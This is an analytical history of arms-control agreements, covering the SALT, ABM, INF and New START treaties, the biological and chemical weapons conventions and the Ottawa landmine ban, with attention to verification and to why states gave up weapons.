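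Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two governments later reduced the limit to one site each.

The other agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union could increase its own from 740 to 950, if each side scrapped older launchers to make room. SALT I did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

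The two governments could sign without inspectors because satellites had improved. The United States had proposed a similar freeze with inspections in 1964. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile factories either. By 1972 satellites could count silos and submarines but not stored missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers. Coe and Vaynman argue from this comparison that better monitoring made the later agreement possible. But the Soviets had also caught up by then, and either change alone might have made them more willing.

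Both agreements prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites and other "national technical means" that the other used to check compliance, and from deliberately hiding what it had promised to limit. These rules worked fairly well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, and this one was far from them. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

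### What each side feared

American officials watched the rapid Soviet build-up "with alarm", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles, so a freeze would restrain only the Soviets. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, warned during the summit that this would be hard to explain to voters. He expected most Americans to ask, if the country needed a missile programme, "why the hell didn't we have one".

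Nixon struggled to get money from Congress for new strategic weapons. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over Safeguard, his planned missile defence, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. The following year the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. But Congress kept paying for multiple-warhead missiles, which added firepower cheaply because they could use existing launchers.

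Safeguard's supporters in the Defense Department had wanted twelve sites, but they backed a limit of one or two for each side when they doubted that Congress would fund more. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they changed their minds after senators appeared willing in 1970 to fund more sites to protect missile fields. By 1971 the Defense Department was demanding four American sites for each Soviet one. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, eventually concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers.

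The Soviets seem to have worried most about American missile-defence technology. There are few Soviet records to confirm this, but their conduct suggests it. They accepted a low limit on defences almost as soon as the Americans proposed it in April 1970. Later that year they offered to sign a treaty on defences alone, and until April 1971 they insisted on settling defences before offensive missiles. They may also have wanted to avoid the expense of a race in defences. The two motives are hard to separate, since a race would have been expensive mainly because the Americans were good at missile defence.

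Nixon was not very interested in the terms. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, describes Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal to improve relations with Moscow. Less than three weeks before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger, "I couldn't care less about it." North Vietnam was then waging a major offensive, and he was thinking about little else.

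### Limits where the Soviets led

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, finds that American negotiators tended to seek limits on weapons where the Soviets were ahead and avoid them where the United States was ahead. The Soviets had more and larger missiles, while the Americans had better computers, electronics and precision manufacturing. SALT I capped the number of launchers but let the Americans make each missile more accurate. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird privately told Nixon that America had "the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union" and could stay ahead at little cost.

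Unlike Laird, the State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban the new technologies on both sides. Kissinger's position was in between, and in 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In his later book on the talks, Maurer argues that steering the competition towards American strengths was a central aim for Nixon, Kissinger and Laird, though they also had to satisfy colleagues who wanted cooperation.

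### Multiple-warhead missiles

Multiple-warhead missiles are a good test of this argument because the United States was well ahead. It began flight tests in August 1968, and the Soviets did not test their own until 1973. If the Americans had mainly feared nuclear war, they would have had a strong reason to ban these missiles, which give both sides more incentive to fire first in a crisis. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, but with several accurate warheads on each, a few missiles can destroy many.

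The arms control agency foresaw this in 1969, when it predicted that the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of their largest missiles by 1978. Four hundred such missiles could then fire 3,200 warheads at about 1,000 American silos. Gerard Smith, the agency's head, proposed freezing both multiple warheads and missile defences where they were. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

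Nixon would not let Smith present the proposal. In April 1970, the White House offered a ban to satisfy Congress, expecting Moscow to reject it. The offer required on-site inspections and prohibited testing and deployment but not production, so the Americans could have kept making a weapon they had nearly finished testing. The Soviets replied by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up.

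Difficulty with verification does not explain why the White House passed up the chance to ban multiple-warhead missiles before the Americans finished testing them in the summer of 1970. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo, but a country had to test the missiles first, and the other side could observe those flights. Kissinger's scientific advisers, the State Department and an outside committee under John McCloy all thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Verification became much harder after the American tests were finished.

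Other officials wanted the Soviets to keep some missile defences, because these gave the Americans a reason to build multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a small Soviet defence would make it "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress". A year later the chief Soviet negotiator raised the possibility of banning missile defences altogether, and Nixon refused to pursue it.

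At first the strategy seemed to work. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, counted about 5,900 warheads on the American missiles that SALT I allowed and 3,700 on the Soviet ones. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a defender of the agreement argues that this lead made up for the larger number of Soviet missiles. But the Soviets began deploying their own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. By September 1990, under the counting rules of a treaty then being negotiated, Soviet missiles carried about 9,400 warheads and American missiles about 8,200.

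Kissinger had begun to regret the omission by March 1973, when he told a colleague that without limits on the Soviet missiles "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing multiple warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States kept the ones it already had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to present it. In November 1974 the two sides agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 multiple-warhead launchers each, more than either had at the time. They signed SALT II, a treaty based on this outline, in 1979, but the Senate never approved it.

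The records show that the White House kept multiple-warhead missiles out of the agreement because it expected to stay ahead. Kieninger calls this decision self-defeating. His case is strong, though it relies partly on hindsight and on alarming forecasts. American intelligence projected up to 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, but there were only about 6,600 in 1990. It is also uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a ban in 1969, since nobody offered one.

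### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The American missiles began arriving in late 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks.

Four years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This was a much larger step than SALT I, which had left both sides' existing missiles in place.

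Satellites could not verify the ban because crews could hide mobile missiles or move them at night. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but became less enthusiastic when they realised Soviet inspectors could then visit American factories. Officials called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because, in theory, the Soviets could have inspected a cereal plant. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

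One Soviet factory was particularly hard to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the two had the same first stage. Opening every container would have revealed too much about the SS-25, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the container. Inspectors could also visit declared bases at short notice and watch crews destroy the missiles.

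The Soviets had changed their minds about inspections too. In August 1986 the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, discussed letting foreigners inspect Soviet forces in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning how disorganised the divisions there were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to suspect that military secrecy was hiding incompetence as well as real secrets.

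### Why the Soviets agreed

The treaty dealt with these missiles because of the SS-20 and NATO's response to it. The new American Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union in a few minutes, so Soviet leaders had something to gain from removing it. NATO's missiles made a trade possible, but it also required a Soviet leader who wanted one. The Soviets first responded to the Pershings' arrival by walking out of the talks, and the missiles had been in place for four years when Gorbachev signed.

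Mass protest had its greatest influence earlier. Huge crowds marched against the missiles in Western Europe between 1981 and 1983, and the American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals drew about a million people to New York in June 1982. The protesters failed to stop the deployment, but they made it politically damaging for Reagan to appear uninterested in negotiating. In November 1981 he proposed eliminating the missiles entirely, an offer known as the "zero option" that few people expected the Soviets to accept. According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle, one of the proposal's sponsors, saw the appearance of seeking arms control as a way to win money for weapons.

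Some historians give more credit to the war scare of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many of them feared the United States.

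The scare may have made Reagan more willing to talk, but it cannot explain the terms, because he had proposed the zero option two years earlier. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, also doubts that Reagan changed course as much as these historians suggest. He finds that the administration kept competing throughout the 1980s and adopted the language of stability to justify cuts in the Soviet weapons that worried it most. The INF Treaty fits this pattern fairly well. The Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, and the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the Americans were stronger. But removing the Pershings did reduce one danger of accidental war, because the Soviets would have had very little time to check a false alarm of a Pershing attack.

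Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 best fits the timing. He wanted to reform an economy in which the armed forces took up perhaps 15 to 17% of national output. The banned missiles were a small part of that spending, but better relations with the West could allow larger cuts. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he refused a deal on these missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on his planned space-based defences. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and the two sides finished the treaty within ten months.

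Vaynman argues that uncertainty about where the other side was heading also helped. While each government felt sure that the other would cheat, a deal was not worth the risk. Gorbachev made the Americans less sure, so a deal with strict inspections became worth trying. This helps explain why the treaty included so much monitoring even though relations were improving. It does less to explain why Gorbachev made most of the concessions, and there is little evidence that Soviet leaders were similarly unsure about Reagan.

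### From launchers to warheads

Once inspectors could enter missile bases, treaties could limit warheads as well as launchers. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It also required the Soviets to give up half their heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have. Maurer and Cameron both see the treaty as a success for the American strategy of limiting Soviet strengths.

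New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections annually. Both met the limits by February 2018.

### How the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President Clinton had tried to amend it to allow more defences, mainly against countries such as North Korea, but Russia refused. Perkovich points out that Russia was complying when President George W. Bush withdrew. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the Americans who had backed it for advantage stopped supporting it.

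The INF Treaty lasted slightly longer. Russia tested and deployed a ground-launched missile that broke the ban, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the prohibited types, which gave Washington another reason to leave. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the treaty had come to favour the other side. That explanation fits the terms Gorbachev had accepted, though it would not excuse the violation.

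Treaty violations had not always ended arms control. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Americans negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviets were still breaking the ABM Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States wanted the INF Treaty in the 1980s despite the cheating, but by 2019 it had less reason to stay in a treaty that did not bind China.

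In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, including inspections and data exchanges, but said it would respect the treaty's limits. President Putin later offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

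The talks did not get far. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had shown little interest in Putin's offer and wanted a "better" agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the Americans had confirmed they were ready to load stored warheads onto missiles and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, but he admitted that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Russian officials have an interest in blaming the United States, and Russia itself had stopped the inspections three years earlier. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

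On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a "peace declaration", which The National published in *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026). Its statement that nuclear war cannot be won repeated the words Reagan and Gorbachev had used at their first summit in 1985, two years before they agreed to destroy any missiles. The declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and the leaders announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

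## Biological and chemical weapons: revulsion, low military value and fear of spread

The missile treaties left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons. States went further with germ weapons and poison gas, banning them altogether in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both conventions built on a 1925 agreement that prohibited only the use of these weapons in war.

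### The Geneva Protocol

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The public was horrified, but military experts were less so. When Britain raised the subject at the League of Nations in 1920, the League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods", as long as armies used it only against soldiers.

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes a similar split at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A committee of experts concluded that governments could protect cities from gas but could not limit its use against enemy forces. The American delegation, under public pressure, overruled them and proposed banning gas from war entirely. The other powers agreed, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

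In May 1925, at a League conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry pointed out that they would no longer be able to buy gas, while their industrial neighbours could still make it. Many of the chemicals also had ordinary commercial uses. The delegates dropped the export ban and on 17 June adopted a separate protocol against using gas in war. At Poland's request, the protocol also covered germ weapons, although scientists consulted by the League had struggled to see how an army could use them.

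Revulsion at gas led states to negotiate a ban, but fear of being put at a disadvantage shaped its terms. The Geneva Protocol treated all countries alike, banning the use of gas but leaving each country free to make and store it. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate. France set the pattern in 1926 by declaring itself bound only towards other members, and only while an enemy and its allies kept to the rules. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that such reservations turned the agreement into a promise not to use these weapons first. The agreement had no means of verification and did not protect colonial peoples. Italy ratified it in 1928 but used mustard gas in Ethiopia, another member, in 1935. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975.

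### Nixon gives up germ weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had bomblets and spray tanks for spreading anthrax, tularemia and several diseases meant to disable rather than kill. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that President Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had produced results. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological warfare, limited research to defence, and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

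The public pressure had begun with chemical weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the Army released nerve agent from an aircraft in a test. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a programme on chemical weapons. According to the chronology CBW Events, Representative Richard McCarthy watched it and later said it showed how little Congress had known. He became one of the leading critics of the US chemical weapons programme. Protesters were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes an April 1969 memo in which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a policy review because he expected more criticism.

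Protest therefore helps explain why there was a review, but not what Nixon decided. The critics had complained mostly about chemicals, but he kept most of those and gave up biological weapons, which had attracted less attention. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) retained lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and exempted tear gas and herbicides from the promise not to use chemical weapons first.

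The secret papers from the review give a better idea of why. The National Security Council staff wrote that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, and the weapons worked too slowly for retaliation. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated that a disease might take two weeks to appear and that striking back might take another two. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would already have done the damage. The staff thought keeping a full arsenal would do unacceptable political harm, with no military benefit to make up for it.

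The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. *NSC Review Group Meeting* (National Security Council, 1969) records that on 30 October Admiral Frank Vannoy suggested infecting an island's defenders with a fever before an invasion. The fever would start within two to four days and last a week or more. He conceded that some children, old people and invalids would probably die. Kissinger was unimpressed, and later told the president that the existing agents were "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

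That remark comes from the minutes of the decisive meeting on 18 November, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first defended the programme. It cost only $7 million a year, and he said it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to a biological attack. But when others questioned its value, he admitted that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Nixon seems not to have worried about being unable to respond. His speechwriter William Safire recalled that he asked whether to keep a few germs as a deterrent, and Nixon answered, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

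Some also feared that biological weapons would spread. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, sent him papers on the high risk and limited usefulness of germ weapons. Meselson and other scientists also warned that by perfecting these weapons the United States would show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could develop biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But he did not mention this when he set out the arguments on biological weapons for Nixon.

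Moral objections barely came up. In October, Kissinger asked whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use biological weapons first, even if it could do so secretly. Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that he could imagine circumstances in which the country would use them first, though he thought it would then be using nuclear weapons as well.

On this evidence, the weapons' low value compared with nuclear arms mattered most. The political damage they caused came second, since it prompted the review and made a marginal weapon seem not worth defending. Fear of spread mattered much less, and revulsion at using disease as a weapon mattered least, although officials may have been reluctant to voice moral objections in front of generals. In public, Nixon emphasised the danger of global epidemics and harm to future generations. Officials had also discussed in private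 that the weapons' effects could not be controlled, but mostly as a military defect.

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, because agreement on chemical weapons looked much harder. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together but accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect three years later. Members may never develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, the convention still binds a country after an enemy has broken it.

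The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Inspection would have been very difficult. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its stock and start again from a small sample. When Britain proposed the treaty, it admitted that verification was not technically possible. But the Americans had refused to ban underground nuclear tests without inspections, so the difficulty alone does not explain why they signed this treaty without them.

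After Nixon's decision, the United States would not have to give up any weapons for a treaty, so even an unreliable Soviet promise was a gain. If the Soviets cheated, the United States would still have nuclear weapons to deter them. At the October meeting, William Cargo of the State Department had said that verification would be a less acute problem if the country limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that after a unilateral limit, Washington could argue for a treaty based on what the United States would gain.

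### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union cheated on the convention soon after signing it. From about 1973, it greatly expanded its germ-weapons work under cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines the unintended consequences of Nixon's decision, of which Soviet disbelief was probably the most serious. Wampler suggests that Soviet officials suspected the Americans had never stopped. The United States still allowed itself to study offensive uses of germs to defend against them. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of anthrax, smallpox and other agents in violation of Nixon's order. This may have confirmed Soviet suspicions, but it cannot have started the expansion of the Soviet program, which was already under way.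 Soviet scientists had also persuaded their leaders that advances in genetics would make better weapons possible.

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. When the United States asked about the outbreak the following year, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave other members no practical way to check this. Meselson, who had advised Kissinger in 1969, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city to map where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military caused the outbreak.

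In the 1990s members tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in July 2001. The monitoring trade-off had arisen again, this time with the United States as the side that feared inspection. The Bush administration doubted that inspectors would catch cheats, and worried that they would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

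Chemical weapons lasted longer because soldiers thought they might need them. Nerve agents act within minutes, and even the threat of them forces troops into masks and heavy suits. In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and officials believed the Soviet Union was better prepared to use such weapons in Europe.

American officials already had doubts about chemical weapons. Vannoy admitted at the October meeting that the stocks were too small for proper retaliation, and Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on gas if the Soviets attacked Western Europe. Mauroni, who thinks chemical weapons were a useful deterrent, complains that Congress failed to distinguish them from biological weapons and so held back their modernisation. The United States made no new chemical weapons between 1969 and 1987. Congress let production resume only after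 requiring the Army to destroy most of its old stock.

Iraq showed that gas could still be useful against a badly protected enemy. From 1983 it used mustard gas and then nerve agents on Iranian troops. UN investigators confirmed the attacks, but Iraq faced few consequences, partly because many governments did not want Iran to win the war. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing as many as 5,000 people. In January 1989 governments met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol.

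Halabja made the humanitarian case for a full ban vivid, but Western governments also worried about who would get chemical weapons next. In 1985, after discovering that Iraq had bought ingredients for them from Western companies, a group of exporting countries began coordinating controls on such sales. By the late 1980s American intelligence believed that as many as 20 countries might be developing the weapons. In 1991 American troops fought the Gulf War fearing an Iraqi gas attack, though none came.

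With the Cold War ending, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The Americans still wanted to keep 2% of theirs until every country with chemical weapons had joined a treaty, and to be free to retaliate in kind. In May 1991, less than three months after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush gave up both demands. His army no longer needed gas, and the United States feared that chemical weapons would spread. Its insistence on keeping some was making it harder to persuade other countries to give theirs up.

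Chemical companies helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it would require inspectors to visit private factories. They did not want to be associated with poison gas, and they advised negotiators on which chemicals to cover and how to protect trade secrets. Several governments held trial inspections at working plants. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. This gave American companies a reason to lobby the Senate for approval, which it gave in April 1997.

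The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, prohibits making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. A member can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected member cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

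The United States proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1984, expecting the Soviets to refuse. After the Soviets accepted the idea in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, as they did during the INF negotiations. The convention's final text allows several days before inspectors get past the perimeter and lets the host cover sensitive equipment. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

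The routine system has worked much better. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both of them years late. The convention now has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have broken it. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to try to kill a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies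 both charges.

### Taboo or uselessness?

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the taboo against gas grew partly by accident, and that neither cruelty nor uselessness explains why states came to treat gas differently from other weapons. High explosives and fire also kill horribly. In his account, governments at The Hague in 1899 prohibited gas shells before anyone had an effective one they would want to keep, and later campaigners and diplomats could build on that precedent. Over time, abstaining from gas became a mark of a civilised country.

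A more cynical explanation is that states ban weapons they no longer need. It accounts very well for which weapons Nixon kept and which he gave up in 1969. It also fits the timing of the chemical weapons ban, which the superpowers accepted only after they stopped expecting to fight each other in Europe.

Price's best evidence comes from the Second World War. American commanders could have used gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, but President Roosevelt had ruled out using it first. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, so fear of retaliation explains American restraint there less well than it explains the restraint between Germany and Britain.

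General Wheeler told Nixon in 1969 that no country had ever been the first to use chemical weapons against another that had them, and cited Italy's attacks in Africa and Egypt's in Yemen. If a taboo were the main restraint, it should have protected weak countries as well as strong ones, but it did not protect the Ethiopians or the Yemenis, or later the Iranians and the Kurds.

Low military value is not a full explanation either. Governments keep plenty of weapons they hardly need, and $7 million a year was a trivial sum for the Pentagon. Nixon's staff thought the germ programme did too much political damage to be worth keeping, and it would have done much less if people had regarded germs as ordinary weapons. The stigma also helps explain why the Soviet Union signed a ban on weapons it wanted, then went to such trouble to hide them.

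Low military value is still a better guide than stigma to which weapons the great powers gave up and when. Stigma made useless weapons harder to keep, but it has been much less effective when commanders found a use for a weapon. In Syria, government forces dropped chlorine on besieged towns to drive people out of basements where they were sheltering from ordinary bombs.

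## Landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban: agreements driven by humanitarian harm

Many generals had doubts about germ weapons and gas, but landmines were cheap, simple and in service almost everywhere. The ban on antipersonnel mines is therefore a harder test of whether humanitarian arguments can persuade states to give up a weapon. An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or trips its wire, and it can stay live for decades. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa to give up these mines.

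### From the operating table to Ottawa

Surgeons provided the first evidence of the harm landmines cause. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Red Cross hospitals near the Afghan border and in Cambodia treated large numbers of people with mine wounds. Stepping on a mine usually tears off part of the leg and drives soil, clothing and bone into what remains, so surgeons often have to operate several times. Robin Coupland, a Red Cross surgeon, described the injuries in medical journals. By the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. That estimate relied on patchy records, and another popular figure, 100 million mines in the ground, now looks much too high.

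In October 1992, six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and a group of American Vietnam veterans, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Governments were then dealing with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. States later discussed autonomous weapons there too. A review of the CCW in 1995 and 1996 produced stricter rules on how armies could use mines, but no ban.

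Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to meet in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return to Ottawa to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and a few other middle powers ran the negotiations, working closely with the campaigners. The rules of the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds majority to settle any dispute.

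At Oslo, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, permission to keep antipersonnel mines that protect antitank mines, the option of a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw during a war. In a forum that required consensus, it could have held up the treaty until it got them. At Oslo, the other states refused, President Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign, and the conference adopted the text the next day.

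The treaty's terms mostly fit a humanitarian motive. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and those able to must help survivors. A treaty meant only to restrain rival armies would not have needed to cover old minefields or care for survivors. But the mine ban treaty leaves out antitank mines, which also kill civilians. Armies valued those more, and many of the ban's supporters would probably have rejected it if it had included them.

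### How the argument worked on governments

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) treats the landmine campaign as a hard case because it tried to change what governments wanted in military policy, where outsiders usually have little influence. One of the campaigners' methods was to associate mines with already stigmatized weapons, above all poison gas. Stigma makes a weapon embarrassing to own or defend, so keeping it hurts a government politically even if no law prohibits it.

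Campaigners also shifted the burden of proof. Critics must normally show that a weapon does unacceptable harm, but once the hospital figures were widely known, campaigners could ask the armed forces to show that mines were useful enough to justify the harm. Duck of Minerva's *Reversing the Burden of Proof* (2012) describes this as a tactic that activists use in particular campaigns, not a general principle that states have accepted.

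Many armies struggled to defend the military value of mines. The Red Cross asked Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, to examine how mines had performed in 26 past conflicts, and his 1996 study found little evidence that they had affected the outcomes. That April, fifteen retired American commanders urged President Clinton to support a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, and a former commander of troops in Korea.

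Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists high uncertainty about policy among the conditions that help civil society campaigns. The mine campaign met this condition because experts disagreed about whether mines were worth having.

Public sympathy probably mattered most where governments were already changing. Princess Diana drew wide attention to landmines when she walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997. Britain and France then firmly backed the Ottawa process in May and June, within weeks of elections that brought new parties to power. Neither country's need for mines had changed that spring, but both had less use for them than during the Cold War, so the new ministers could do something popular while giving up little militarily.

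### Who stayed out, and the American case on Korea

*Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) lists 166 members of the Mine Ban Treaty and 31 states outside it. Those outside include Russia, China, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, and they hold nearly all the remaining antipersonnel mines. Most of them have a disputed border or a hostile neighbour.

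The United States is an exception, and it justified its refusal by the need to defend South Korea. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and American commanders wanted mines to slow a North Korean attack until reinforcements arrived. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that the mines in Korea now belong to South Korean forces. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because the treaty also forbids members to help anyone else use mines, and in a war an American general would command both South Korean and American troops.

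American policy on antipersonnel mines outside Korea has depended mainly on who was president. In 2014 the Obama administration gave up the mines everywhere except Korea, and the White House said it hoped eventually to join the treaty (DoD News, 2014). The first Trump administration reversed this policy in 2020. President Biden restored the limits in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2022), and Trump removed them again in December 2025. The situation in Korea does not explain these reversals, because they concerned the use of mines elsewhere.

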